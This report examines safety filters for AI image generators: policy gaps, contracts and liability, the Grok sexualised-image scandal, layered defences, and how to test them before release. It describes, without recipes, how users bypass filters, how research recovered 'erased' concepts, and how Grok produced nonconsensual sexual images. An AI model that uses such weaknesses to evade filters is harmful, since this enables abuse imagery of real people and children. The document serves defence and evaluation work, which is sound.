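### Where the policy and the filter disagree

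Azure's default filter appears not to block one of the most common kinds of abuse, even though Azure's policy forbids it.

By default, Microsoft's filters for image models block sexual content of medium or higher severity in both prompts and images. Their definition of low severity includes fashion modelling and "racy display", so an edit that puts a real colleague in a bikini would probably count as low and pass. Yet Microsoft's code of conduct bans sexually suggestive content, as well as intimate content made without consent, even when it isn't explicit. Azure also checks prompts for depictions of public figures, but this check doesn't cover a colleague who isn't a public figure.

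Loosening the threshold widens this gap. If a customer blocks only high-severity content, the sexual-content filter will also pass erotic and pornographic pictures without the most explicit detail. It will still block the high category, which includes child sexual exploitation. Microsoft still prohibits all the pornography, so a customer can use a setting Microsoft offers and produce images that break its rules.

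This is understandable, because a stricter threshold would also block images for swimwear shops, and no classifier can check consent. Microsoft expects the deployer, who knows what the app is for, to add the missing rule. But a deployer that reads only the policy may believe the host has already added it.

### How much the deployer learns about the filter

Some developers publish safety documentation. OpenAI's system cards, for example, give failure rates from the company's own tests, but a deployer can't assume that the same rates hold in its app, especially if it has chosen the "low" setting. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content in eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others, so a deployer with many Polish-speaking or Hindi-speaking users should test prompts in those languages.

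Once the product is running, the deployer learns about the filter mainly from blocked requests. OpenAI advises deployers to log the few details it gives about each block and show users a general message, which also gives abusers fewer hints. Google has offered more detail through optional settings, listed in Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, that return a fuller reason for each block and detailed safety attributes for the input text. With these, a deployer could see whether it is blocking many borderline requests or a few flagrant ones.

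None of this reveals a successful bypass, because the software reports it as an ordinary success.

### Who pays if somebody sues

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages. Developers advertise indemnities to business customers, and a deployer might assume they cover abusive images.

OpenAI's promise about its models' output covers claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. One of its several exclusions applies when the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. The terms don't state whether choosing the "low" setting counts as disabling a safety feature, so a deployer that intends to use that setting should get a written answer first.

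Microsoft's promise also covers only intellectual property, and *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists its conditions. Customers who can configure the safety system must instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test their product for copied material, fix significant problems and keep a report, which they must show Microsoft if someone sues. There are no additional requirements for image models.

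Under these copyright promises, the developer may pay if a film studio sues over a picture of its character, but the deployer gets no help if a schoolteacher sues over a fake nude. Microsoft's copyright scheme would also be a decent model for handling abuse claims, since it rewards customers who can prove they tested, but neither company's terms offer a similar arrangement for intimate images.

Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs when a third party brings a claim related to the customer's application. The agreement limits most liability to what the customer paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months, but this limit doesn't apply to indemnities like this one. A small app that spent $20,000 on images in a year could owe far more than that if a victim sued both companies. A very large buyer can presumably negotiate better terms.

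### What a deployer should get in writing

Standard terms leave out much of what a deployer needs to run a filter. Five things are worth negotiating for.

The deployer should ask the developer for test results on the exact model version and filter setting it will use. It should ask for separate results for each category of prohibited image, including edits to uploaded photos, and for the developer's definition of a success. It also needs the false block rate to judge how many more acceptable requests a stricter setting would block. OpenAI's agreement entitles customers to request an auditor's report once a year, but that report covers the company's security policies and controls, so it can't replace a test of the image filter.

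Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI notifies customers when an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, with 30 days' notice. A new model that draws more realistic bodies could make abuse worse, but OpenAI might not have to notify customers about it because it adds to what the service can do.

Developers also retire old models, which forces everyone still using them to switch. OpenAI retired DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 in May 2026 and shut down GPT Image 1 that October. A deployer should have at least enough time to repeat its tests on the replacement. Thirty days' notice seems reasonable for a planned change, but the developer should make urgent safety repairs at once and explain them afterwards. The developer should also warn the deployer about serious bypasses it discovers through other customers.

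The contract should settle who keeps which logs and for how long. At a minimum, the deployer needs to be able to connect a complaint to a user, a request, a model version and the filter setting in force at the time. OpenAI recommends logging the request ID when a call fails. A deployer would be wise to log it when a call succeeds too, because it will have to investigate requests that got past the filter. The developer should agree to preserve its matching records when the deployer reports abuse. Storing users' private photos for a long time creates its own risk, so most records should be deleted fairly soon unless somebody has flagged them.

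It is harder to get a developer to commit to a repair deadline. OpenAI warrants that its service will match the documentation, but otherwise sells it "as is" and doesn't promise to correct defects. A developer can't honestly guarantee to eliminate every bypass by a set date, but it can promise to acknowledge a report within hours, block the reported method within a day or two, and tell the deployer if it can't. The deadline should be shortest for bypasses that produce CSAM or nude images of real people. Until the developer blocks the method, the deployer needs to be able to tighten the filters or turn off image editing.

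Finally, the deployer needs a right to switch the feature off without a financial penalty. It can usually remove the feature from its own app at any time, but it may still have to pay for images it no longer generates. Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer that has committed to a minimum spend generally can't cancel that commitment. Having to pay either way gives the deployer a reason to leave a faulty feature running. The contract should suspend the minimum payment while a serious safety fault remains unfixed.

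The deployer should also check that it has permission to test the filter by attacking it. Microsoft's code of conduct lets customers generate otherwise prohibited content to evaluate Microsoft's generative services, but only if they follow the company's testing rules and the law.

Most small companies can't negotiate any of this. They can still build an off switch, keep their own logs, run a fixed set of test prompts every week to detect unannounced changes, and choose a supplier with better standard terms. A company too small to do even that should probably not let users edit photos of people.

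### One case of misuse

A contract between the developer and the deployer determines which company pays, but the victim never signed it, and it doesn't settle who deserves the blame. Five criteria help assign blame: each company's control over what happened, its knowledge of the danger, its cost of preventing the harm, its profit, and whether it could have foreseen the harm.

Suppose a photo-editing app licenses a model through an API. Users complain that the filter refuses their holiday pictures, so the company switches to a looser setting, as the developer's documentation allows. A method for bypassing the filter, already posted on a public forum, spreads among the app's users, and a few hundred of them make nude pictures of people they know.

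Someone should first try the method at the default setting. If it also works there, the looser setting didn't cause these pictures, although the deployer may still deserve blame for responding slowly. If it works only at the looser setting, the deployer's decision to loosen the filter was a direct cause.

### Is the user alone responsible?

At the end of 2025, people on X used Grok to sexualise photos of women and, in some cases, children. When the American broadcaster NPR asked X about this, a spokesperson pointed to a statement that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it (*Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images*, NPR story published by Michigan Public, 2026). Elon Musk, who owns X, had posted much the same thing earlier that day. The Irish minister Patrick O'Donovan also placed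 the responsibility on the user.

There are good reasons to blame the user. In the photo-app case, the user picked the victim and was the only one who knew for certain that she hadn't agreed. The user could also have prevented the harm simply by not making the request. Punishment might deter some of the people who treat this as a joke, and a company's bad filter doesn't excuse them.

The deployer shares the blame for a picture with the user who made it, because one user has no control over the filter setting or over what the next user does. The deployer can restore the default filter setting for every user in an afternoon, while the police would have to find several hundred people one by one, often with no complaint to start from.

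Profit also counts against the company. X responded early in the scandal by restricting much of Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, called it "insulting" that people could still get the service by paying.

Musk also argued that other companies' tools could undress people too, so the pressure on X was a form of censorship. Wired had reported that Google's and OpenAI's generators could put people in bikinis. If governments ignored equally bad products, X had a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but that would be a reason to investigate the other companies as well. Likewise, the company behind the photo app can't defend its looser setting by showing that a rival uses the same one.

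### How far does the toolmaker share the blame?

Ben Winters, director of AI and privacy at the Consumer Federation of America, told NPR that X's position was an "attempt to abdicate responsibility". Winters argued that the user wasn't acting alone, because the image wouldn't exist without the company's tool.

A generated picture depends on the developer and the deployer, but also on the cloud host, the app store and the maker of the phone. Because so many companies are necessary, dividing responsibility among them requires looking at what each one decided and what it knew.

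Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, makes the stronger argument that the images resulted from "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at xAI, the company behind Grok. A coalition of fifteen groups had asked for an investigation of xAI's image tool in August 2025, more than four months before the scandal. xAI also controlled both the generator and the network where the pictures appeared. It is hard to see how the company could argue that it lacked control or could not have foreseen the harm.

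Of the two toolmakers in the photo-app case, the deployer looks worse. It chose the looser setting to keep its customers happy. After what happened with Grok, any company that relaxes a sexual-content filter on an editor for real people's photos can foresee what some users will try. The deployer could also easily have adopted the rule that allows swimwear on invented people but not as an edit to photos of real ones.

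The developer still bears some responsibility, because it offered the looser setting and must have expected customers to use it. A developer that sells looser filtering as a feature can't claim that a customer who selects it has tampered with the product. Some developers also earn slightly more when the filter blocks less. Black Forest Labs, for example, charges only for images that pass the filter. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of a scandal, so they are unlikely to determine anyone's decisions.

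The developer could bear more of the blame if it had seen the same bypass in other customers' traffic and told nobody, because the deployer would then have made its choice without the most important fact. In this case the method was on a public forum, so the deployer could have found it too.

### What if no safeguard is certain?

*Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich. AlgorithmWatch supported an EU ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent, but objected to holding companies liable for every conceivable use of a product. Nobody can guarantee that a filter will never fail, and people keep discussing new ways around it. The organisation would therefore limit liability to companies that failed to put adequate safeguards in place.

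The objection to holding a company liable on the basis of one filter bypass alone is sound. Under that rule, a careful company and a careless one would face the same claim for the same picture. The careful one would gain less from its extra work, and might stop offering image editing or refuse every photo with a person in it. Developers of open-weight models would have the most to fear, because they can't fix copies that other people are running.

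This position protects the photo app less than its operator might hope. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann want to spare systems that people can bypass only "with considerable effort". But once a bypass method is posted on a forum, others can copy it with almost no effort, even if it was hard to find. An adequate filter can therefore become inadequate within days without anybody changing it. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann also expect companies to keep reviewing their safeguards and to take corrective action after misuse.

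One proposal would hold whoever removes a safeguard responsible, rather than the provider of the underlying model. That fits a company that strips the refusals out of an open-weight model. It fits the photo app less well, because the app used a setting that the developer had supplied. The deployer is responsible for choosing that setting, and the developer is responsible for making sure it was safe enough to offer.

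The hardest part is deciding which safeguards are adequate. A company can always call its safeguards reasonable, and outsiders rarely see the test results. A standard of adequacy will protect victims only if deployers must produce evidence, such as failure rates for each content category and the dates when they learned of a bypass and stopped it.

### Dividing the blame

In the photo-app case, the user is fully to blame for making the picture. The deployer is responsible for loosening the filter without checking for known bypasses, and for every day the user's bypass keeps working after the deployer could reasonably have discovered it. The developer is responsible for any serious weakness it knew about and did not disclose, and for failing to repair its own checks within a reasonable time.

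If the deployer had kept the default and reported the bypass within hours, most of the companies' share of the blame would move to the developer. If it had run an open-weight model with no filter of its own, nearly all of that share would be the deployer's. A cloud host that had received repeated warnings and done nothing would also deserve some of the blame.

If the bypass was new and difficult, and both companies had good filters and blocked it the same day, the user is much more to blame than either company on all five criteria except profit. But a fake nude of the first victim is still circulating, and the person who made it may be anonymous, have no money, or be fourteen years old.

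One could argue that the companies should compensate her anyway, since they earn money from the product and can spread the cost over millions of users. That would treat her injury as a business cost without accusing anyone of negligence, and it would be fairer to her than leaving her to sue a teenager. But it would also bring back liability for failures that nobody could have prevented, which might put a small developer out of business even if a large company could absorb it. A capped compensation fund, with contributions based on the number of images each product generates, would avoid the worst of that problem.

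## Strengthening each layer of the filter

A company deserves more blame for a bypass if better defences were available and it didn't use them. Most of these defences are well known. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists many of them, including data cleaning, refusal training and output controls, as ways to prevent sexual deepfakes. None is reliable enough on its own for a product with millions of users, and combining them helps less than their separate success rates suggest.

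### Checking the prompt

The oldest defence is a text classifier, a small model that reads the prompt and returns a score for each kind of prohibited content. To build one, a company collects thousands of texts, labels each as safe or unsafe, and trains the model to predict the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that this kind of classifier is never given the written policy and has to infer it from the examples. If the policy changes, the company must retrain the classifier. The check is fast, though, and takes little compute.

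OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives accuracy scores for the company's free moderation service. Each score combines precision, the share of flagged items that are prohibited, with recall, the share of prohibited items that are flagged, and a perfect classifier would score 1. In tests on text in September 2024, the service scored 0.950 on sexual content, 0.872 on sexual content about minors and 0.822 on graphic violence. The service also checks images for sex, violence and self-harm, but the document gives no accuracy figures for images, so a deployer that uses it on images has to measure its accuracy itself.

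In the newer method, a language model judges the prompt against the company's written policy, so the company can change a rule by editing a sentence. An early open version, *ShieldGemma* (2024), used different instructions for user requests and model answers, and its policy on sexual content allowed medical terms and sex education. OpenAI appears to have moved towards this method for its image generator this year. It described the prompt check in ChatGPT Images 2.0 as a set of safety classifiers, and the one in version 2.5 as policy checks by a language model.

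Judges are slower and cost more than classifiers. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of all computing power in some recent launches. It also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform a judge that works from the policy alone. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs a small classifier first and sends only the content it flags to the judge. This saves money, but content the classifier misses never reaches the judge.

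OpenAI has released judges of this type, called gpt-oss-safeguard, for anyone to download. According to OpenAI's technical report, they handle only text, so a deployer can use them on prompts but not on images. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Canadian institute Mila, told Fortune (2025) that publishing such models helps attackers as well as defenders. A small company will probably still be safer with a public judge than with none, provided it has other checks that outsiders can't download.

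The main weakness of any prompt check is that it has to predict what the picture will look like. In April 2026, OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce prohibited images through ChatGPT Images 2.0, and an AI grader picked out the pictures that broke the rules. The prompt check would have stopped 77.2% of the requests behind those pictures, but only 47.8% in the slower "thinking" mode. In that mode, the model itself turns many bad requests into harmless pictures, so the requests that still produced prohibited pictures were presumably less obvious.

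OpenAI's system cards for versions 2.0 and 2.5 don't give a false block rate. Outsiders can see roughly how much the prompt check stops, but not how many harmless requests it refuses.

### Checking uploads

Hash matching is the most dependable check for abuse images that are already catalogued. Similar images get similar hashes, so comparing two hashes produces a distance rather than a yes or no. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a commercial service that returns every matching image with its distance. A deployer that accepts larger distances will catch more altered copies but also make more false matches.

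The comparison needs very little computing power, and the lists are available to small companies too. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house for abuse reports, has a list specifically for AI-generated CSAM. According to OpenAI, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offers eligible small businesses and start-ups a matching service that takes little technical expertise to set up.

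NCMEC also runs Take It Down, which collects the digital fingerprints of nude images of people who were under 18 when the picture was taken. In a letter to a US senator, OpenAI said it checks every image uploaded to its products against this list, except those from customers that meet strict conditions. This stops someone from uploading a girl's leaked nude to make more versions of it.

*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build a classifier for new CSAM. A few organisations train a model on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids handling material that is usually illegal to possess. This combination can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit.

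A company that buys one of these classifiers usually can't find out which method it uses, how often it misses AI-generated images, or whether it is less accurate for some skin tones. François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, so vendors have faced little pressure to publish error rates. A deployer that doesn't know where its classifier is weak can't add another check there, though vendors may worry that publishing weaknesses will help abusers.

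In November 2026, OpenAI released a new CSAM classifier, which vetted organisations can use free of charge (OpenAI, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). According to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, in early internal tests, the classifier cut the number of images people had to review by 48% while finding about as many abusive images as OpenAI's existing system. The share of flagged images that were abusive therefore roughly doubled.

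That saves a lot of work for reviewers, who have to look at this material all day. But it doesn't show how many abusive images both systems missed, which is the figure a deployer needs most. OpenAI has also published a model card for the classifier, the kind of document François and colleagues called for in April.

To apply stricter editing rules to ordinary photos of children, the deployer needs an age estimate for every upload that shows a person. Age estimates are least useful around 18, because nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old by looking. The deployer can set the cut-off well above 18 and accept that this will block some edits young adults try to make to pictures of themselves.

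A similar check covers real people. It only has to determine whether the upload shows a person realistically, which is much easier than determining whether the person consented and doesn't require identifying them or keeping a database of faces. Generated images used to have flaws that distinguished them from real photos, but good generators now leave few, so it is safer to treat every realistic person as real. The drawback is that users can't freely edit realistic characters they invented, which will annoy novelists and game designers.

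### Training the model to refuse

The developer can also train the model to handle prohibited requests safely. In the simplest version, the model learns to refuse them. OpenAI's thinking mode instead changes the request into a harmless one and draws that, an approach the company calls safe completion.

In OpenAI's April test, 22.0% of the pictures generated in standard mode broke the rules before the other checks were applied. In thinking mode, where OpenAI ran the same prompts several times to collect enough failures, the figure was 6.7%. OpenAI attributes the difference to the training. Thinking mode also takes longer and uses more computing power because the model plans before it draws.

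Safe completion can also over-block, and this is harder to notice than a refusal. If a historian asks for a field hospital in 1916 and gets clean bandages and no wounds, the log will record a successful request. Counting refusals won't reveal the problem, so somebody has to compare what people asked for with what they received.

Refusal training also seems to work unevenly, as the gap between political and sexual prompts in OpenAI's version 2.5 test suggested. Training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule, and that tendency is less likely to hold for requests unlike the training examples.

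### Removing a concept from the model

A more drastic approach is to make the model unable to draw the prohibited content at all. The developer can start by keeping that content out of the training data, but a model can combine things it learned separately. Even if every abuse image is removed, a model trained on both images of children and adult pornography may still be able to produce one.

Removing too much training data can make a model worse at drawing ordinary pictures. Stability AI heavily filtered adult material from the training data for version 2.0 of its open-weight model Stable Diffusion, released in November 2022. The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people. Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1 about two weeks later.

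Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to delete a concept from a trained model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota et al., 2023) introduced the best-known early method. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. At each step, the model can predict the noise both with and without the prompt, and the difference between the two predictions shows the direction in which the prompt is pulling the picture.

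The researchers kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained a second copy to move in the opposite direction whenever the prompt named the unwanted concept. For that concept, the second copy learned to predict:

plain − η × (concept − plain)

Here "plain" is the frozen model's prediction without the concept's name, "concept" is its prediction with the name, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The method needs only the concept's name, not new pictures. Because it changes the model itself, someone who downloads the model can't remove the safeguard by deleting code from the surrounding software.

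In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham and colleagues were able to recover supposedly erased concepts with all seven erasure methods they tested, although erasure had looked promising for open-weight models. The methods had largely broken the link between a word and a type of picture, but the models kept much of their ability to draw the picture.

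Later researchers trained models to resist attempts to recover erased concepts. Zhang and colleagues, in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training* (2024), found that a straightforward version of this training made ordinary pictures worse, so they added a second training goal to protect quality. Stronger erasure tends to have this problem because concepts overlap. Removing nudity from a model may also make it worse at generating swimmers, babies and Renaissance paintings.

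A deployer should therefore treat erasure as a way to reduce the number of bad pictures that reach the next check. Erasure is more useful in an open-weight model, where the checks around the model are easy to remove, than in a model that runs only on the developer's servers. OpenAI's cards for versions 2.0 and 2.5 describe refusals and checks at length but don't mention erasure.

### Steering the picture as it forms

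Steering leaves the model unchanged and intervenes while it draws. Schramowski and colleagues introduced an influential version in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023). Diffusion models normally exaggerate the pull of the prompt so that the picture follows it more closely. Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts a second pull, towards a written list of unwanted concepts such as violence and nudity:

plain + s × [(prompted − plain) − g × (unwanted − plain)]

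The number s sets how closely the picture follows the prompt, and g sets how hard the system pushes away from the unwanted concepts. g is zero wherever the picture isn't heading towards one of those concepts, so a harmless landscape should come out almost unchanged. The system can also start pushing a few steps late, which preserves the overall composition.

The researchers collected about 4,700 real user prompts that often led to disturbing pictures. For these prompts, Stable Diffusion produced something inappropriate about 39% of the time, compared with about 9% with steering at its strongest setting. Classifiers judged the images, so the exact figures depend on the classifiers' errors.

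That was a large improvement for a method that requires no training, but 9% is far too high for a mass-market product. The model also has to make three predictions per step instead of two, which makes each picture slower or more expensive to generate. Stronger settings change more of the picture, and the system can only avoid concepts that somebody thought to list. On an open-weight model, whoever runs the software can switch steering off.

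Steering makes the most sense for a deployer that runs its own diffusion model and can't afford to retrain it. Such a deployer can add a concept to the list in minutes, for instance when a disturbing trend appears over a weekend. OpenAI's two cards don't mention steering.

### Checking the finished picture

The first widely used output filter came with Stable Diffusion in 2022. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. The filter compared these numbers with those for a fixed set of forbidden concepts and blocked the picture if it was too similar to any of them.

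The documentation didn't explain which concepts the filter covered. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando and colleagues found that it targeted only sexual content, not violence or gore. A company that installed it to protect children from gruesome pictures would have had no easy way to know that it didn't block them. Several fields in CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, including the model description, still read "More information needed".

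Open filters have improved a lot since then. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a Google model with 4 billion parameters that takes a picture and a written policy and answers whether the picture breaks it. Google trained the model on about 10,000 generated pictures for each policy and 120,000 real ones. Another Google model, Gemini 2 Flash, labeled the pictures. ShieldGemma 2 computes a score from how likely it is to answer "yes" rather than "no", so deployers can choose their own threshold.

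Google tested the model on roughly 500 generated pictures for each policy:

| Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 87.6% | 89.7% |
| Dangerous content | 95.6% | 91.9% |
| Violence and gore | 80.3% | 90.4% |

It therefore missed 8% to 10% of the prohibited pictures. The competing GPT-4o mini caught every violent picture, but about 60% of the pictures it flagged as violent were acceptable.

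The precision figures, such as the 87.6% in the sexual test, would be lower in a real product, so a deployer can't use them in its own plans. In that test, 39% of the pictures were prohibited, which implies that *ShieldGemma 2* wrongly flagged about 8% of the acceptable ones. At the same rate, a product with 10 million daily requests would wrongly block about 800,000 of them. The real number should be much lower, because Google generated its test pictures to probe the limits of the policy, while most users want birthday cards and holiday scenes.

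The model also did worse on pictures from another source. Google relabelled the relevant pictures in UnsafeBench, a public dataset, according to its own policies. On sexual content, the model's score on a combined measure of precision and recall fell from 88.6% to 64.2%. It still did better than the competitors, but the drop suggests how much worse a filter can perform when the pictures change.

ShieldGemma 2 checks one image at a time, without the surrounding conversation. It isn't meant to catch harm that comes from combining a harmless picture with the words printed on it, such as a threat written across a portrait. Google didn't train it on deceptive images, and the model's standard policies have no separate category for CSAM. A deployer needs other tools for these cases.

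OpenAI's current output check is a reasoning model that can examine text and pictures together. In the April test, it would have caught 87.3% of the prohibited pictures in standard mode and 76.9% in thinking mode. According to OpenAI, it evaluates pictures step by step as they form, so it can block a prohibited one before anyone sees it. To avoid delays, OpenAI has also let its safety judge finish some reviews after the user receives an answer. That may be fine for a mildly rude cartoon, but a deployer shouldn't do it with edited photos of people, because a user could save a fake nude before the review ends.

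In the September figures for version 2.5, the checks worked much better for some subjects than for others. Among prompts that didn't end in a harmless picture, OpenAI's Sunburst model and the checks around it blocked 99.4% of the sexual ones, about 96% of those involving violence and gore, and about 78% of those for pictures that help with wrongdoing. These percentages include requests that the prompt check refused. A picture that helps someone commit fraud can look like an ordinary document, which makes it harder to recognise than a naked body.

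OpenAI also tested a second model, Flare, which showed users prohibited pictures slightly more often than Sunburst did (1.41% against 1.09%). The gap was wider for violence and gore (1.93% against 0.64%). A deployer that switches to another model from the same developer should therefore test the filter again, even if the documentation describes the same layers.

### Why the failure rates don't multiply

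Suppose a prompt check and an output check each miss 10% of attempts to generate prohibited images. If their errors are independent, meaning that a request that gets past the first check is no more likely than any other to get past the second, only 1% of attempts get past both. But if half of the requests that get past one check also get past the other, 5% get through. For a product that receives 10,000 such attempts a day, that is 500 prohibited images instead of 100.

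OpenAI's April test is unusually useful here because it applied both checks to the same prohibited pictures:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited pictures before the checks | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Missed by the prompt check | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Missed by the output check | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Expected to pass both if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Actually passed both | 3.9% | 12.5% |

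The errors were close to independent, which is encouraging. In standard mode, 27 pictures passed both checks, compared with about 20 expected if the errors were unrelated, and the difference could be partly chance. The overlap was small perhaps because one filter checks text and the other checks the image, so they can fail in different ways. The errors of two image classifiers would probably overlap much more, especially if both were trained on the same labels. A deployer that follows a Gemini-based check with ShieldGemma 2 should expect some shared errors, because Gemini labelled ShieldGemma 2's training data.

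But testing on a fixed list of prompts probably understates how often both checks will miss the same request in a real product. Users who keep rewording a request are in effect searching for the cases that both checks miss, and when they share wording that works, those cases become a larger part of the traffic.

The grader can also hide errors it shares with the output check, because the table leaves out any prohibited picture that both miss. The grader was another AI model, and OpenAI counted a picture as prohibited only on a consensus of ten of its judgements. People should grade at least a sample of the pictures.

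Both checks will also pass anything the policy forgot, and so would a tenth layer enforcing the same rules.

Refusal training provides the clearest warning against multiplication. Thinking mode cut the share of prohibited pictures from 22.0% to 6.7%. If the later checks had still missed only 3.9% of them, users would have seen a prohibited picture in about 0.26% of cases. The actual figure was 0.84%, more than three times as high and almost the same as the 0.87% in standard mode. The training had removed many of the pictures that the checks would have caught anyway. (In OpenAI's September test, version 2.0 let through 1.64%, so none of these rates is a fixed property of the product.)

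Each layer also wrongly refuses some permitted requests. Two checks that each refuse 1% of permitted requests will together refuse nearly 2% if their errors are independent. In a product with 10 million requests a day, the second check adds almost 100,000 wrong refusals daily. It adds fewer if the two checks tend to refuse the same harmless requests. The best second layer catches prohibited pictures that the first misses and blocks few permitted pictures that the first allows. A deployer can only find such a layer by testing the two together.

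### Check every picture, whatever the prompt looked like

The order of the checks matters less than whether passing one lets a user skip another. Suppose again that two checks each catch 90% of attempts, with independent errors. If either check can block a picture, together they catch 99%. If the output check runs only when the prompt check flags the prompt, and the picture is blocked only if both flag it, they catch 81%, which is less than either check would catch alone.

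According to OpenAI's figures, skipping the output check whenever a prompt passed the prompt check would have let 156 of the 685 prohibited pictures reach users in standard mode, instead of 27. In thinking mode, 242 would have reached users instead of 58. Deployers will be tempted to skip the output check in these cases because most prompts are harmless and checking every picture costs money.

An output check is also the only protection for a user whose innocent prompt produces gore, since there is nothing in the prompt to block.

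The deployer can still save money by running a small, fast image classifier on every picture and sending only the flagged ones to a slower judge. The classifier's threshold should be low enough to flag anything doubtful. The judge should also check a random sample of the unflagged pictures, so that the deployer can find out what the classifier misses. If either check crashes or takes too long, the product should withhold the picture rather than show it unchecked, even if the cause is only a busy server.

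For edits, the output check should receive the original photo as well as the edited one, so that it can detect changes such as the removal of a woman's coat. Comparing the two pictures makes it possible to refuse all sexual edits of real people while allowing swimwear on invented ones. ShieldGemma 2 examines single pictures, so a deployer that uses it would have to add this comparison itself.

### When to remove the function instead

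A developer can stop offering a risky function instead of adding another filter. A product that accepts no uploads can't be used to turn a colleague's photo into a fake nude, so its developer doesn't have to train a classifier for this, choose a threshold or estimate how many cases it misses. The European Union also lists usage restrictions as a safeguard.

Removing the upload function works only if the server enforces the removal. Hiding the button in the newest version of an app leaves the function available to anyone who has an older version or sends requests another way. Removing uploads also doesn't stop synthetic CSAM, gore or a fake picture of a president, since none of these requires an upload.

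Deployers can easily underestimate how many harmless requests they block by removing a function. Suppose that 1 million of the 10 million daily requests are edits of photos with people in them, and that these produce 300 of the 500 prohibited images. Removing the editing function for such photos prevents all 300 but also blocks almost a million harmless requests, more than 3,000 for each prohibited image. The stricter threshold considered earlier refused about 250 harmless requests for each prohibited image it prevented.

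By this measure, improving the filter is better than removing the function if the improved filter can meet the deployer's limit. If the limit is one fake nude a day and tests can't show that the filter gets anywhere near it, improving the filter isn't enough. It would be hard to justify keeping the function for holiday photos to a schoolgirl whose classmates could use it to make fake nudes of her.

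The deployer can remove part of the photo editing function. Google, for example, limits photo editing in Gemini to adults. A stricter rule would refuse to edit any photo that appears to show a child. A product can also allow edits to the background and then copy the original pixels of every person back into the finished picture. Users can then still remove a lamppost, but the model can't change anyone's body or clothes. The model could still place someone in a scene that never happened, so the other checks have to stay.

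All these partial versions depend on a detector, such as one that finds the people in a photo, and it will sometimes miss someone in a crowd or in the dark. But detecting a person is much easier than judging whether that person is being abused, and mistakes are easier to recognise in testing. The deployer can also err on the side of caution, since mistaking a statue for a person only stops somebody from editing the statue.

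OpenAI says it often launches new models with stricter policies and more computing devoted to safety, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. A deployer could introduce functions in a similar way, starting with pictures generated from text, then adding background edits, and allowing edits to images of real people only once tests support it. Because users rarely miss a function they never had, holding one back is much easier than taking it away from millions of people after a scandal.

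## Testing the filter before release

The deployer should write the test plan before running any tests, because holding back a function until tests support it only makes sense if the function could fail them. The plan needs to state who will try to get past the filter, how many tries they get, what counts as a prohibited picture, and which failure rate in each category would stop the release. A company that settles these points after seeing the results can nearly always find a way of counting that lets the product pass. A written plan also lets an outsider repeat the test.

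### Whom the filter has to stop

Three groups of people can make a filter fail, and each needs a different test.

| Group | Who does the testing | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Volunteers making permitted requests, including photo edits | Prohibited images nobody asked for; false block rate |
| Casual evaders | People without technical training, with about 20 tries each | Share of testers who get a prohibited image |
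| Determined attackers | Skilled red team and automated search, with a fixed budget | Attack success rate; time until the first success |

Testers can easily overlook ordinary users because those users aren't attacking the filter. A new product has no logs of user requests to sample, so the deployer can use requests from a similar product or pay people to try the new one for a week.

Testers who play casual evaders should be allowed to use any method already posted on a public forum. The share of testers who get past the filter matters more than the share of attempts that do, as it does with real accounts.

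Determined attackers use software and make thousands of attempts. Published tests keep finding some way through the filter, so a deployer that demanded a perfect score would never release anything. A more useful test measures how long a bypass takes to find and whether other people can copy it. Testers can give each bypass they find to a novice. If the novice succeeds too, casual users will be able to use the method as soon as somebody posts it, and the deployer should count it as a failure against them.

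### Testing the whole product

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, sent the same 5,940 photo-editing requests to two versions of an image editor from the Chinese company Alibaba. The copy on their own computers carried out every request. Alibaba's commercial service, which uses the same underlying model, blocked 6.8% of all requests and 61.9% of those involving sexual images, so testing the model alone would not have revealed this filtering.

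A deployer needs to test the app exactly as customers will get it, with the same prompt rewriting, web search and filter settings. The test should cover the phone app, the website, teenagers' accounts, the main languages and any older versions that still work.

Testers also have to decide whether the product may suspend their accounts. Both settings are worth testing, because leaving suspensions on measures what a real user could get before losing the account, while turning them off gives testers much longer to look for weaknesses.

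### What the public benchmarks measure

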